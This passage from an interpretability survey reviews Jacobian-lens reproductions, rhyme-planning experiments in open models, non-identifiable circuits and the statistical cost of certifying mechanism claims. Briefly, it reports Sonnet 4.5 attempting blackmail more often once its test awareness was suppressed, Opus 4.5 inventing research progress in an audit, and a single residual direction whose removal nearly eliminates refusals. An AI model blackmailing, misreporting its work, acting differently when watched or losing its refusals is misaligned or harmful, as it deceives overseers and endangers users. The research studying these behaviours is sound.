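The test also covered only two models, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, from a family on which the logit lens works unusually well. Too little data is a less likely explanation, because the tester used 30 passages and then 150, while Gurnee and colleagues needed only 10 to beat the other lenses on Claude. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the J-lens's early ranks about twentyfold, but it still did not outperform the alternative. The result is good evidence that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly in small GPT-2 models. It provides little evidence about whether the J-lens can reveal intermediate steps. Testing that would require prompts that GPT-2 can solve and that have a known unstated word.

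### Later tests on open models

*JLence*, a public code repository, documents a reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with about 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It partly supports the idea that size matters. In the middle of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the logit lens predicted the next token as well as the J-lens or better. At one middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter model, the J-lens was right 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. (Sonnet 4.5 is presumably much larger and doesn't fit this trend.)

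The France swap worked on these models too, but *JLence* includes a control that applies the same swap to a prompt about Germany, where it should do nothing. It did nothing in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but in Gemma 2 9B, Beijing replaced Berlin with a probability of 0.72, higher than the 0.42 it reached in the prompt about France. The swap seems to have replaced something like "European country", which is closer to Nanda's simpler explanation than to a distinct concept of France.

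The separation of flexible from automatic processing did not reproduce on any of the models. After the Spanish–French swap, they named French as the language but also continued the passage in French. The table shows how much Gemma 2 9B's scores fell when *JLence* removed 40 directions that summarise the J-space, or the same number of random ones:

| Directions removed | Multi-step reasoning | Automatic tasks |
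|---|---|---|
| J-space | −35.6% | −17.4% |
| Random | −31.8% | −42.9% |

Removing random directions hurt reasoning almost as much as removing the J-space directions. The latter did spare the automatic tasks, but the workspace account also requires the harm to reasoning to be specific to those directions, and it was not. *JLence* attributes the failure to the size of the models and to its simpler way of choosing directions. Gurnee and colleagues chose new directions at each token, while *JLence* used a fixed set of 40, which may miss most of what they removed. When *JLence* also chose new directions at each token, on the Qwen models, reasoning did not collapse and removing random directions did at least as much damage.

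A list with "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) looked for this information in the J-space of three open models and did not find it, even with nonlinear probes. Its lists mixed grammatical terms such as "noun" and "pronoun" with tokeniser noise. The lens also can't name a concept that has no token of its own. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection to which Blank contributed, partly solves this for Qwen 3.6 27B with a lens that covers 13,731 words and phrases such as "ice cream". The collection also provides J-lenses for eight open models, and Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* lets anyone read lists from other models in a browser.

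The word lists also depend on the method's settings. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly. Using the last pass as the end point, as one would in an ordinary transformer, gave useless lists, but a different end point gave readable ones. Interventions with the new vectors then changed the models' answers as predicted. Without that check, choosing the end point that gave sensible words would have been a forking path, an analysis choice made because of the result it gave. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that another variant, which computes the derivatives by modified rules, can make different directions stand out, especially in early layers.

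### How much of the workspace comes from the lens

Gurnee and colleagues base the comparison with a global workspace partly on the J-space's structure. Its contents persist from token to token, and the next MLP amplifies J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. Ostrow (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, shows that the lens preferentially finds directions with similar properties: small changes along them grow from layer to layer, stay roughly constant across tokens and act alike in different contexts. Some of the apparent structure may therefore reflect how the lens selects directions. Ostrow takes no position on whether these directions form a workspace. This selection doesn't obviously explain why swaps in Claude affected some tasks but not others, so that result is more important to reproduce.

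The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark, but their commentary notes that evidence is still missing for ignition, their term for the way information enters the brain's workspace suddenly and completely. They proposed presenting a stimulus at graded strengths, such as an image at varying contrast, and checking whether J-space representations switch on suddenly at some threshold. Gurnee and colleagues then ran a related test, mixing the input embeddings of two countries in varying proportions. In early layers the activation followed the mixture smoothly, but from about 38% of the depth it jumped from one country to the other. Because the prediction could have failed, this is better evidence than another resemblance noticed afterwards. But it is not specific to workspaces, since other researchers had already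 found such sharp boundaries in the middle layers of language models. In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues consider the case for a global workspace inconclusive, partly because a transformer has no clearly separate modules to which a workspace could broadcast.

### What a word list is good for

In the email scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors of their 28 test-related tokens from Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of responses that openly called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. They conclude that recognising the test had helped restrain the model. Nanda suggests that the intervention may simply have stopped Claude from writing such words, which would affect whatever it wrote next. Nanda still expects some real effect, since before the intervention Claude had not attempted blackmail even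 in responses that didn't mention a test. A control could forbid the 28 tokens in the output without changing the activations.

Nanda was more impressed by a case in which the lists suggested an explanation he would not have thought of on first reading. In an audit, Opus 4.5 searched the web and received invented results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored these results in its reply and reported made-up research progress instead. While it processed the false results, the lists contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection", suggesting that it had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to plant instructions in its input.

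Nanda expects the J-lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives, and would like to see data on how often it does. Gurnee and colleagues also report lists of words that they could not make sense of, and have not measured how common these are. Nanda considers the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for validating them. He would run it early in an investigation and treat a suggestive word as some evidence, but not conclusive.

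## Signs of planning in rhymed poems, retested on open models

Researchers had been using rhymed poetry to test for planning for more than a year before the Jacobian lens failed on it in Qwen. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

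A model could produce that line by improvising, writing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last word. Or it could plan, settling on "rabbit" first and then choosing words that lead up to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) recounts that the researchers set out to show that the model didn't plan. They expected to find two parallel paths, one favouring last words that made sense and one favouring last words that rhymed. They found signs of planning instead, so wishful thinking is a less likely explanation here than in most exploratory work.

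### Features for "rabbit" before the line begins

The researchers used a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it works with a few active features, but it uses them to predict an MLP's output from its input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe the cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

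a(k) = f(E(k) · x(k)), and then ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over layers k ≤ ℓ

Here x(k) is the residual stream at layer k, a(k) holds the feature activations, f sets small values to zero, E and D are learned matrices, and ŷ(ℓ) is the estimated output of the MLP in layer ℓ. Haiku's transcoder had 30 million features.

If researchers replace the MLPs with these features and freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for one prompt, the input to each feature becomes a sum of contributions from earlier features. An attribution graph shows the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows, so a researcher can start at "rabbit" and trace backwards. The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the real one, and it can't explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from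 about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They treat the graphs as hypotheses to test by intervening on the real model.

The graph for "rabbit" led back to the newline token at the end of the first line. At that token, before the model had written any of the second line, features for the sound of "grab it" promoted features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote about "a powerful habit" instead, so the words before the rhyme changed too. They then suppressed both words' features and added a "green" feature from another poem, one token at a time. This changed the probability of the last word only at the newline.

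In another test on 25 randomly chosen poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so they may not have counted strictly. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder missed such features in the other poems or Haiku doesn't always plan.

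### A retest with missing settings

Nobody outside Anthropic can inspect Haiku's weights or its transcoder. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that Anthropic gave no numerical steering strength and no baseline probabilities for this experiment. Nobody can repeat the intervention exactly without knowing the strength, and readers need the baseline to tell how much effect it had.

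Jacopin tried the experiment on four open base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and two sizes of Qwen3. Six open cross-layer transcoders were available for these models, and Jacopin tested seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. To replace the missing strength, Jacopin tried eight values between 0.5 and 100 at every token of the prompt. The best value ranged from 1 to 25 across the combinations, so any single setting would have misrepresented most of them.

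Jacopin also had to find the features differently, because no tools existed for drawing attribution graphs with these transcoders on ordinary hardware. Jacopin instead compared each feature's output direction with the whole vocabulary, kept features that pointed to English words, and grouped them by rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. This method finds features that make a model write a word immediately, but it may miss features for a word the model will write later. The size of the effect also depended heavily on which feature was injected. In one Qwen3 combination, injecting a different feature increased the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the baseline.

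One test poem has a third line ending in "about" and a fourth line missing its last word. Jacopin subtracted features for words that rhyme with "about" and added one for "around". In Gemma, the probability of "around" rose from about 0.00000005 to 0.48. In Llama, a different target word reached 0.85, and in one Qwen3 combination the target word reached 0.009. In the other four combinations, the probability stayed below 0.000005, far too low to affect what the model writes.

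All seven curves had the same shape as Anthropic's, flat with a single spike. But the spike was at the last token of the prompt, just before the missing word (in one case, a token earlier), and adding the vector at the newlines had no effect. A vector added at the last position can raise a word's logit directly, while one added earlier can only affect it through attention. Random features also had their effect mostly at the last token, where they raised the probability of the words they most promote, though never above 0.003. The spike's position therefore shows where almost any vector has the most effect, and only its height depends on having chosen rhyme features.

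Reproducing an effect requires only the same pattern of results, but reproducing a mechanism also requires showing that the same kind of internal parts produce it. As Jacopin writes, "Getting the curve is not the same as getting the circuit." Here the parts were different. The features Jacopin was supposedly suppressing were already inactive at the last token, so subtracting them only pushed the output away from certain words and didn't remove a plan.

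Jacopin had missed this distinction before. The first version of Jacopin's earlier paper, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), presented such a curve as a replication of Anthropic's planning site. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin explains that the effective site was the last prompt token, and withdraws some reported feature activations because the code had read them after the MLP instead of before it. When Jacopin read three of these rhyme features before the MLP, their activations were exactly zero.

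The third part of Anthropic's finding, that features for the coming rhyme are active at the newline, was not reproduced either. Jacopin classified every active feature at several positions in one prompt per combination. In Gemma, none of the features at the newlines pointed to the rhyme, compared with 0.28% in the middle of lines. In Llama, 1.02% did at the newlines and 2.06% in the middle of lines.

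### When the injected word counts as its own success

A model with only one word left to write has nothing to plan, so Jacopin cut the poems off after the third line, let the models write the whole fourth line, and applied steering at the newline before it. This produced 8,640 lines, including the unsteered controls.

The intervention had a strong but brief effect. With one of Gemma's transcoders, it made "around" the first word of 703 out of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the original rhyme. In Haiku, the injected word came at the end of a line that led up to it, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

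Jacopin had decided beforehand to count the lines that ended in the injected word's rhyme group. By that measure steering seemed to work slightly, but a line that starts with "around" and simply repeats it at the end also counts as a success. Jacopin recounted the Gemma lines under stricter rules. The table shows the original rule and two of the stricter ones:

| Endings counted as redirected | Unsteered lines (of 720) | Steered lines (of 720) |
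|---|---|---|
| All in the injected rhyme group | 21 | 38 |
| Only if the last word isn't the injected word | 17 | 23 |
| Only if the injected word is nowhere in the line | 17 | 0 |

The first difference is nominally significant (p = 0.03) and the second isn't (p = 0.42). The last row is too weak to show that steering removes rhymes the model would have produced by itself, as Jacopin concludes. Only 17 steered lines lack the word "around", and at the unsteered rate fewer than one of them would end in the right rhyme group. The strictest rule is therefore biased against finding an effect, just as the original rule was biased in favour. The second row is the fairest of the three, and it gives no clear evidence of redirection. The experiment could have detected a rate above about 6% in any of the four model–transcoder pairs tested, so an effect like Haiku's 70% would have been obvious.

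All these tests depend on transcoder features, which might be the wrong ones, so Jacopin's last experiment on Gemma 2 2B used none. Two poems were identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. Jacopin replaced the entire residual-stream vector at the newline after that word with the vector from the other poem, at every layer, and let the model write the fourth line. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the swap, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The two newline vectors differed, so the newline contained some information about the preceding word, but the model made little or no use of it for the rhyme.

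### Larger open models

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran a similar swap on 14 models from three families. The table shows how often the next line used the swapped-in rhyme when they replaced the vectors at all layers, either at the last word of the first line or at the newline.

| Model | Swap at the last word | Swap at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
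| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

None of the ten other models exceeded 7% at the newline. Probes could still predict the coming rhyme there in the largest model of every family, so this is another case of information that is decodable but apparently unused. In Gemma 3 27B, the influence moved from the last word to the newline around layer 30, and five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the newline's effect. These results come from only five pairs of prompts.

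A second group sought money on the research-funding website Manifund because it thought Anthropic's evidence was too thin. Its paper, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), used a different method. It averaged activations over many lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token. Of 23 models, only versions of Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly when the difference was added at the newline.

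In Gemma 2 9B, the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. After "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally favoured "every trick", but when steered towards words like "pain" it favoured "sun and rain". Transferring the steered outputs of two attention heads reproduced 59–93% of the shift in four examples. This is the closest match to Anthropic's account in an open model, but it concerns whole families of rhymes rather than features for a particular word such as "rabbit".

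Steering at the last word worked in all 23 models, and Maar and colleagues conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan. This evidence is weaker, because changing the last word's vector in an early layer is almost the same as typing a different word, and even a model that only improvises would then choose a different rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore also deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the models fill in that word again. The models chose the original rhyme more often than chance. But an improvising model that ends its line as soon as a rhyming word fits would also pass this test, because the cut then comes where such a word is likely.

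*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a model plans only if its internal representation of a future word both causes it to write that word and shapes the preceding text to fit. Qwen3 14B meets this standard over very short distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activates features for "accountant" before writing "an", and setting such features to zero makes "an" less likely. In couplets, steering the rhyme features toward a new rhyme at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with that rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models mostly retrieved the rhyme from the first line when the second line was nearly over.

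In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and features for "habit" affected the output only at the last step. The same model did meet their criteria for planning on some programming tasks. The criteria require a feature that points to the exact future word, so they would not detect a plan that specified only a sound.

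### Three readings of the difference

Jacopin's results do not refute Anthropic's, and Jacopin doesn't claim that they do. They leave room for at least three explanations:

| Reading | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Only larger models plan at the newline | In several families, models trained alike start to use the newline above a certain size |
| The tools miss plans in small models | Attribution graphs find rhyme-word features at the newline in a model like Gemma 2 2B, and suppressing them changes the line |
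| Anthropic described more than it had shown | Across many poems, suppressing Haiku's planned-word features changes the ending no more often than suppressing other equally active features |

Size clearly matters within Gemma 3, but Gemma 2 9B uses the newline and the larger Llama 3.1 70B doesn't. Something in the architecture or training must therefore matter too, but nobody has identified it.

The swap of the whole newline vector counts against the second reading, at least for Gemma 2 2B and for plans stored at that token. Jacopin's feature-based tests still lack a positive control. Running them on Gemma 3 27B, where swapping the newline vector does change the rhyme, could provide one. If they found no planning there either, their failure to find it in small models would be weak evidence that those models don't plan.

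The third reading can't easily explain why Haiku built sensible lines towards "green". But injecting a word only shows that Haiku can write towards a word placed at the newline, not how often it does so unprompted. The suppression experiments test that more directly, but the detailed ones cover a single couplet. Only Anthropic can extend them to a random sample of poems, with matched control features and published baselines, which would show how common planning is in Haiku.

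## Different circuits that explain the same behaviour

Jacopin's steering curves looked like Anthropic's, although different internal parts produced them. The same problem arises within a single model, where an intervention may change the output exactly as two rival explanations predict.

In the standard example, from *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct name is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the incorrect one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56.

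### A circuit of 26 attention heads

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads carry out these steps. They call these heads a circuit, meaning a part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour.

| Heads | Claimed role |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token, induction and previous token heads | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
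| S-inhibition heads | Pass this on to the last token, so that later heads attend less to "John" |
| Name movers | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying if the name movers are missing |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, which has the same grammar but no right answer. They then inserted one head's output from the second run into the first, but only along the routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. If Mary's lead over John shrank sharply, that head was contributing directly to the answer. Three heads, the name movers, stood out. To check that these heads copy whatever they attend to, the researchers computed what each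 would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Repeating the search with the name movers as the target led to the S-inhibition heads, and further repeats traced the circuit back to the names.

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences, and left the MLPs unchanged. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the original logit difference, 0.46 less than the full model's. They use "faithfulness" to mean how closely the circuit matches the full model's performance.

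But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, was just as faithful, with a gap of only 0.1. And when the researchers removed all three name movers from the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Faithfulness therefore can't tell which heads the model uses. The researchers added a stricter requirement, completeness: if one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, the two should still perform alike. With F for the average logit difference, C for the circuit, M for the full model and K for any set of heads in the circuit,

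|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K

Unlike the smaller circuit, the 26-head circuit passed when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a program that searched for the worst K found sets with gaps as large as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues report this as a failure of their circuit, and say that the sets usually mixed heads from several classes in no recognisable pattern.

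The recipe also led to a falsifiable prediction. If the model looks for the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should cause errors. With "Mary had a good day" inserted between the two parts, the model preferred John 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. This supports the idea that GPT-2 small detects duplicates, but it is weaker evidence about which heads do so. The researchers also concede that one could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

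### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can test every subset of 144 heads, so in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

XOR can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". To explain how a network computes XOR, a researcher has to identify which formula it uses and which neurons hold the intermediate results. Both can be ambiguous. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when only one input is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron computes OR if activations above 0.3 count as "on", but AND if the cut-off is 0.7.

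The researchers looked for subnetworks that compute XOR without error when everything else is deleted, then listed all the ways to read the neurons in each one as logic gates. They also started from two candidate formulas and looked for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. Neurons passed only if swapping their activations between inputs changed the output exactly as the formula predicted.

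| What they counted in one XOR network | Number |
|---|---|
| Subnetworks that compute XOR without error | 85 |
| Consistent readings per subnetwork, on average | 535.8 |
| Explanations found by starting from subnetworks | 45,543 |
| Perfect placements of the two formulas | 159 |

The total is large partly because two subnetworks that differ in a single connection count as separate explanations. The ambiguity in the last row is more serious. Both formulas had placements that passed every swap, so the test could not establish which formula the network used.

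When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that starts from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that starts from formulas. Choosing the sparsest explanation still left more than one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, which suggests that models with many tasks may be less ambiguous. But in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers don't claim that large language models have the same problem, but they say that anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why.

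### Mappings flexible enough to fit random networks

In language models, researchers rarely expect an intermediate result to occupy whole neurons. They allow it to be spread over an activation vector h and look for a reversible function φ that gathers it into a few coordinates. To swap the result between two inputs, they apply φ to both activations, exchange those coordinates, and convert back:

h(new) = φ⁻¹( φ(h) with the chosen coordinates taken from φ(h′) )

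Here h comes from the original input and h′ from the other one. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of these swaps after which the network gives the output the proposed algorithm predicts. Researchers train φ to maximise this score.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, a perfect score is possible for any pairing of an algorithm and a network that both solve the task. The proof needs four further assumptions: the possible inputs are countable, as texts are; different inputs produce different activations at every layer; every layer can lead to every output; and the network has enough neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order. Because each input produces distinct activations, φ can work like a lookup table that identifies the input and arranges the coordinates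 so that every swap gives the required answer. The researchers call this an extreme form of overfitting, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a φ from limited data.

They often could in their experiments, which used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and the task with Mary and John. The proposed algorithm's only intermediate result is whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a small reversible neural network as φ, the score on held-out sentences reached 100% in models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer φ scored almost perfectly at every step, including before training began. A linear φ came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and its score rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

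Flexible functions did not fit every algorithm in practice. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, an algorithm that stores the first vector scored about 50% with every type of φ. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their φ was too small to fit this algorithm.

Restricting φ to linear maps made the test informative in the Pythia experiment, but the restriction assumes that models store information linearly, and there is evidence that they store some concepts nonlinearly. A researcher who drops the restriction to find such concepts may end up with a φ that performs the algorithm's computation itself. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much nonlinearity to allow. Running the same search on random networks would reveal when φ is far too flexible, but it would not show which of two algorithms the trained network uses if both fit that network and neither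 fits the random ones.

### A swap that creates its own effect

Linear swaps can mislead as well. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, examined swaps along a single direction v of length 1. With a for the activation on one prompt and b for the activation on another, the swap changes b to

b + (v · a − v · b) v

Suppose the activations have just two coordinates, with a = (1, 0) on prompt A and b = (−1, 0) on prompt B. No later part of the model uses the first coordinate, so the answer depends only on the second. The model would change its answer if the second coordinate were 1.

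| What is swapped into B | New activation | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | None |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | None |
| The whole vector | (1, 0) | None |
| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Changes as if A's feature had been copied |

Only the first coordinate differs between the prompts, and only the second affects the answer, so the model isn't using this activation to distinguish the prompts. The diagonal swap makes it look as though it is. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant.

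The hidden neurons of an MLP have many disconnected directions, in which their activations can change without affecting the layer's output. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has at least 2,304 independent ones, because 3,072 neurons feed into an output of 768 numbers. A program that searches for the most effective direction can easily combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one. Makelov and colleagues found this in the Mary and John task. Swapping one direction in an MLP layer seemed to transfer information about the names' positions, although that layer contributed almost nothing to the circuit Wang and colleagues had described.

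They found the same effect in factual recall, where it may explain why other researchers could change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues show that a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit, so the edit can work by activating a dormant route.

They conclude that directional swaps can still be useful. In the residual stream they found a direction that seems to carry the names' positions, and they confirmed its role by checking how it interacted with the heads already known to use this information. The example in the table also suggests an easy precaution, which is to compare each directional swap with a swap of the whole vector and to look for an explanation if only the directional swap works.

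Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so applying it would reject good explanations along with bad ones. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credit the examples with advancing the field.

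The disagreement is partly about what a successful swap should show. Méloux and colleagues point out that Wu and colleagues also defended their method by arguing that its explanations predict and control the model's behaviour. The diagonal direction in the table would meet that standard, since changing it changes the answer, but it wouldn't explain how the model normally tells the prompts apart. A researcher who reports such a direction therefore has to say whether they are claiming that it predicts and controls the model's behaviour or that the model normally uses it.

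### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why several explanations can fit equally well, each calling for a different remedy. One is underspecification, where the observations are compatible with several explanations, usually because nobody has intervened or because the data never separate two concepts. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* gives the example of a translation model tested on sentences in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the model choose the Spanish masculine form could stand for "doctor" or for "male", and only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. A sentence about a man who isn't a doctor might settle the question, but more sentences like the original ones would not.

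A behaviour is overdetermined when the network actually contains several mechanisms that can each produce it alone. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers if either of them does. Each circuit is perfectly faithful by itself, and removing one doesn't change the model's answers. Anyone who reports only one circuit has left out half of the mechanism, even though the data aren't at fault.

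Researchers can reduce underspecification by restricting which explanations they allow, for example by limiting the size of a probe or preferring simple accounts. Overdetermination requires more thorough interventions, such as removing the name movers and their backups together. But simplicity can't decide between explanations that are mirror images of each other, because they are equally simple, and researchers often don't know in advance which interventions will separate redundant mechanisms.

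The paper also defines identifiability in general terms. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the network (which interventions, on which inputs), a class of allowed explanations, and a measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error, ignoring trivial differences such as renamed parts. Otherwise it is non-identifiable. More prompts don't break a tie for lowest error. Neither does asking fewer questions when some explanation answers them all correctly, because dropping a question can only add to the tied explanations.

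### What it costs to certify a claim

Even when the evidence can settle a claim in principle, doing so may take many trials. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the minimum number. It considers a procedure that runs interventions one after another and may at some point declare the claim true. The procedure is a certificate at level α if the probability that it ever declares a false claim true is at most α.

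The cost depends on how hard it is to distinguish the actual mechanism, θ, from the most similar mechanism θ′ for which the claim would be false. The researchers measure this by the information distance

D* = max over w of [ min over θ′ of Σ w(a) · KL(θ, θ′; a) ]

The index a runs over the available experiments, and w(a) is the share of trials that use experiment a. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence one trial gives for θ over θ′. The researcher chooses the mix of experiments that gives the most evidence against whichever alternative θ′ is hardest to distinguish from θ under that mix.

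If D* is zero, no amount of data can certify the claim. The procedure will declare it true with probability at most α, as it might if the claim were false. If D* is positive, certification is possible, and any certificate that is sure to succeed needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D*

trials, where log is the natural logarithm. For α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, that is 2.996 / 0.01, or about 300 trials.

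A claim about attention heads shows what a D* of 0.01 means. Suppose the claim is that swapping a particular set of heads changes the model's answer on more than 90% of prompts. If the true rate is μ, then D* = μ log(μ/0.9) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/0.1), which gives these minimum costs at α = 0.05:

| True success rate | D* | Average trials needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 94% | 0.010 | 290 |
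| 92% | 0.0024 | 1,300 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |

Halving the gap to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of prompts needed for the test. A set that works on 89% of prompts makes the claim false, even though it barely differs from one that works on 91%.

D* also depends on what the researcher can observe. He and colleagues built two networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs have the same probabilities at a chosen delay. If an experimenter can only set the input and read the output at that delay, D* is zero for any claim that distinguishes the two networks. If the experimenter can also record one suitable internal unit, about 17 trials give odds of 20 to 1. Outsiders lose the ability to make such recordings when a company offers a model only through an API.

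### Equal accuracy, different heads

He and colleagues then measured circuit sizes in language models on the task with Mary and John. They used pairs of prompts that differ in which name is repeated, and therefore in the right answer. They replaced the outputs of some heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs from the other prompt, and counted a success if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of heads whose replacement succeeds on more than a set share of pairs, here 90%.

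Pythia-160m exists in ten versions whose training differed only in the random seed. All ten were between 91% and 99% accurate. One attention head was enough in two versions, while four versions needed two heads and three needed three. In the last version no two heads were enough, and the smallest sufficient set that the search found had five. The best single head changed the answer on 99.4% of pairs in one version and 23.6% in another.

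The circuit also changed during training while accuracy stayed almost the same. In one run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 onwards, but the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. A researcher studying an earlier checkpoint would have described a different circuit for the same behaviour.

GPT-2 small needed three heads by this measure, which does not contradict the 26 that Wang and colleagues described. For the smaller count, He and colleagues looked for the fewest heads that could switch the answer at the last token. Wang and colleagues also included backup heads and the heads that act at earlier tokens to identify the repeated name. Which heads make up the circuit for a task therefore depends on what they are required to do.

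Researchers usually estimate a success rate from a batch of prompts and compare it with the threshold. With 100 prompts, a rate near 90% has a standard error of three percentage points. He et al. simulated this practice on GPT-2 small and five similar models, using claims that were false by half a percentage point. The estimates supported the false claims 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000. Their certificates supported a false claim in none of 3,600 runs.

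Finally, they ran a preregistered test of the theory on seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were the one with the two names, naming capital cities, and answering multiple-choice questions. After a search had proposed sets of heads, the researchers registered each claim, its candidate sets and the predicted number of interventions needed to certify it, before running new interventions. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, compared with the 80% they had expected.

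They certified claims about refusal in the same way. In five models, removing one direction from the residual stream reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65–91% to at most 1.4%. It took 120 to 200 trials to certify that removing some such direction works.

### What a certificate covers

Each of the 220 certificates concerns a claim that some set of at most k heads is enough. One working example proves such a claim, however the researcher found it. Proving that no smaller set is enough requires ruling out every smaller set. In these models, that took about a thousand interventions for all single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for all pairs. He and colleagues also certified 118 such claims. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the upper and lower limits on the circuit's size were equal, so they knew its exact size.

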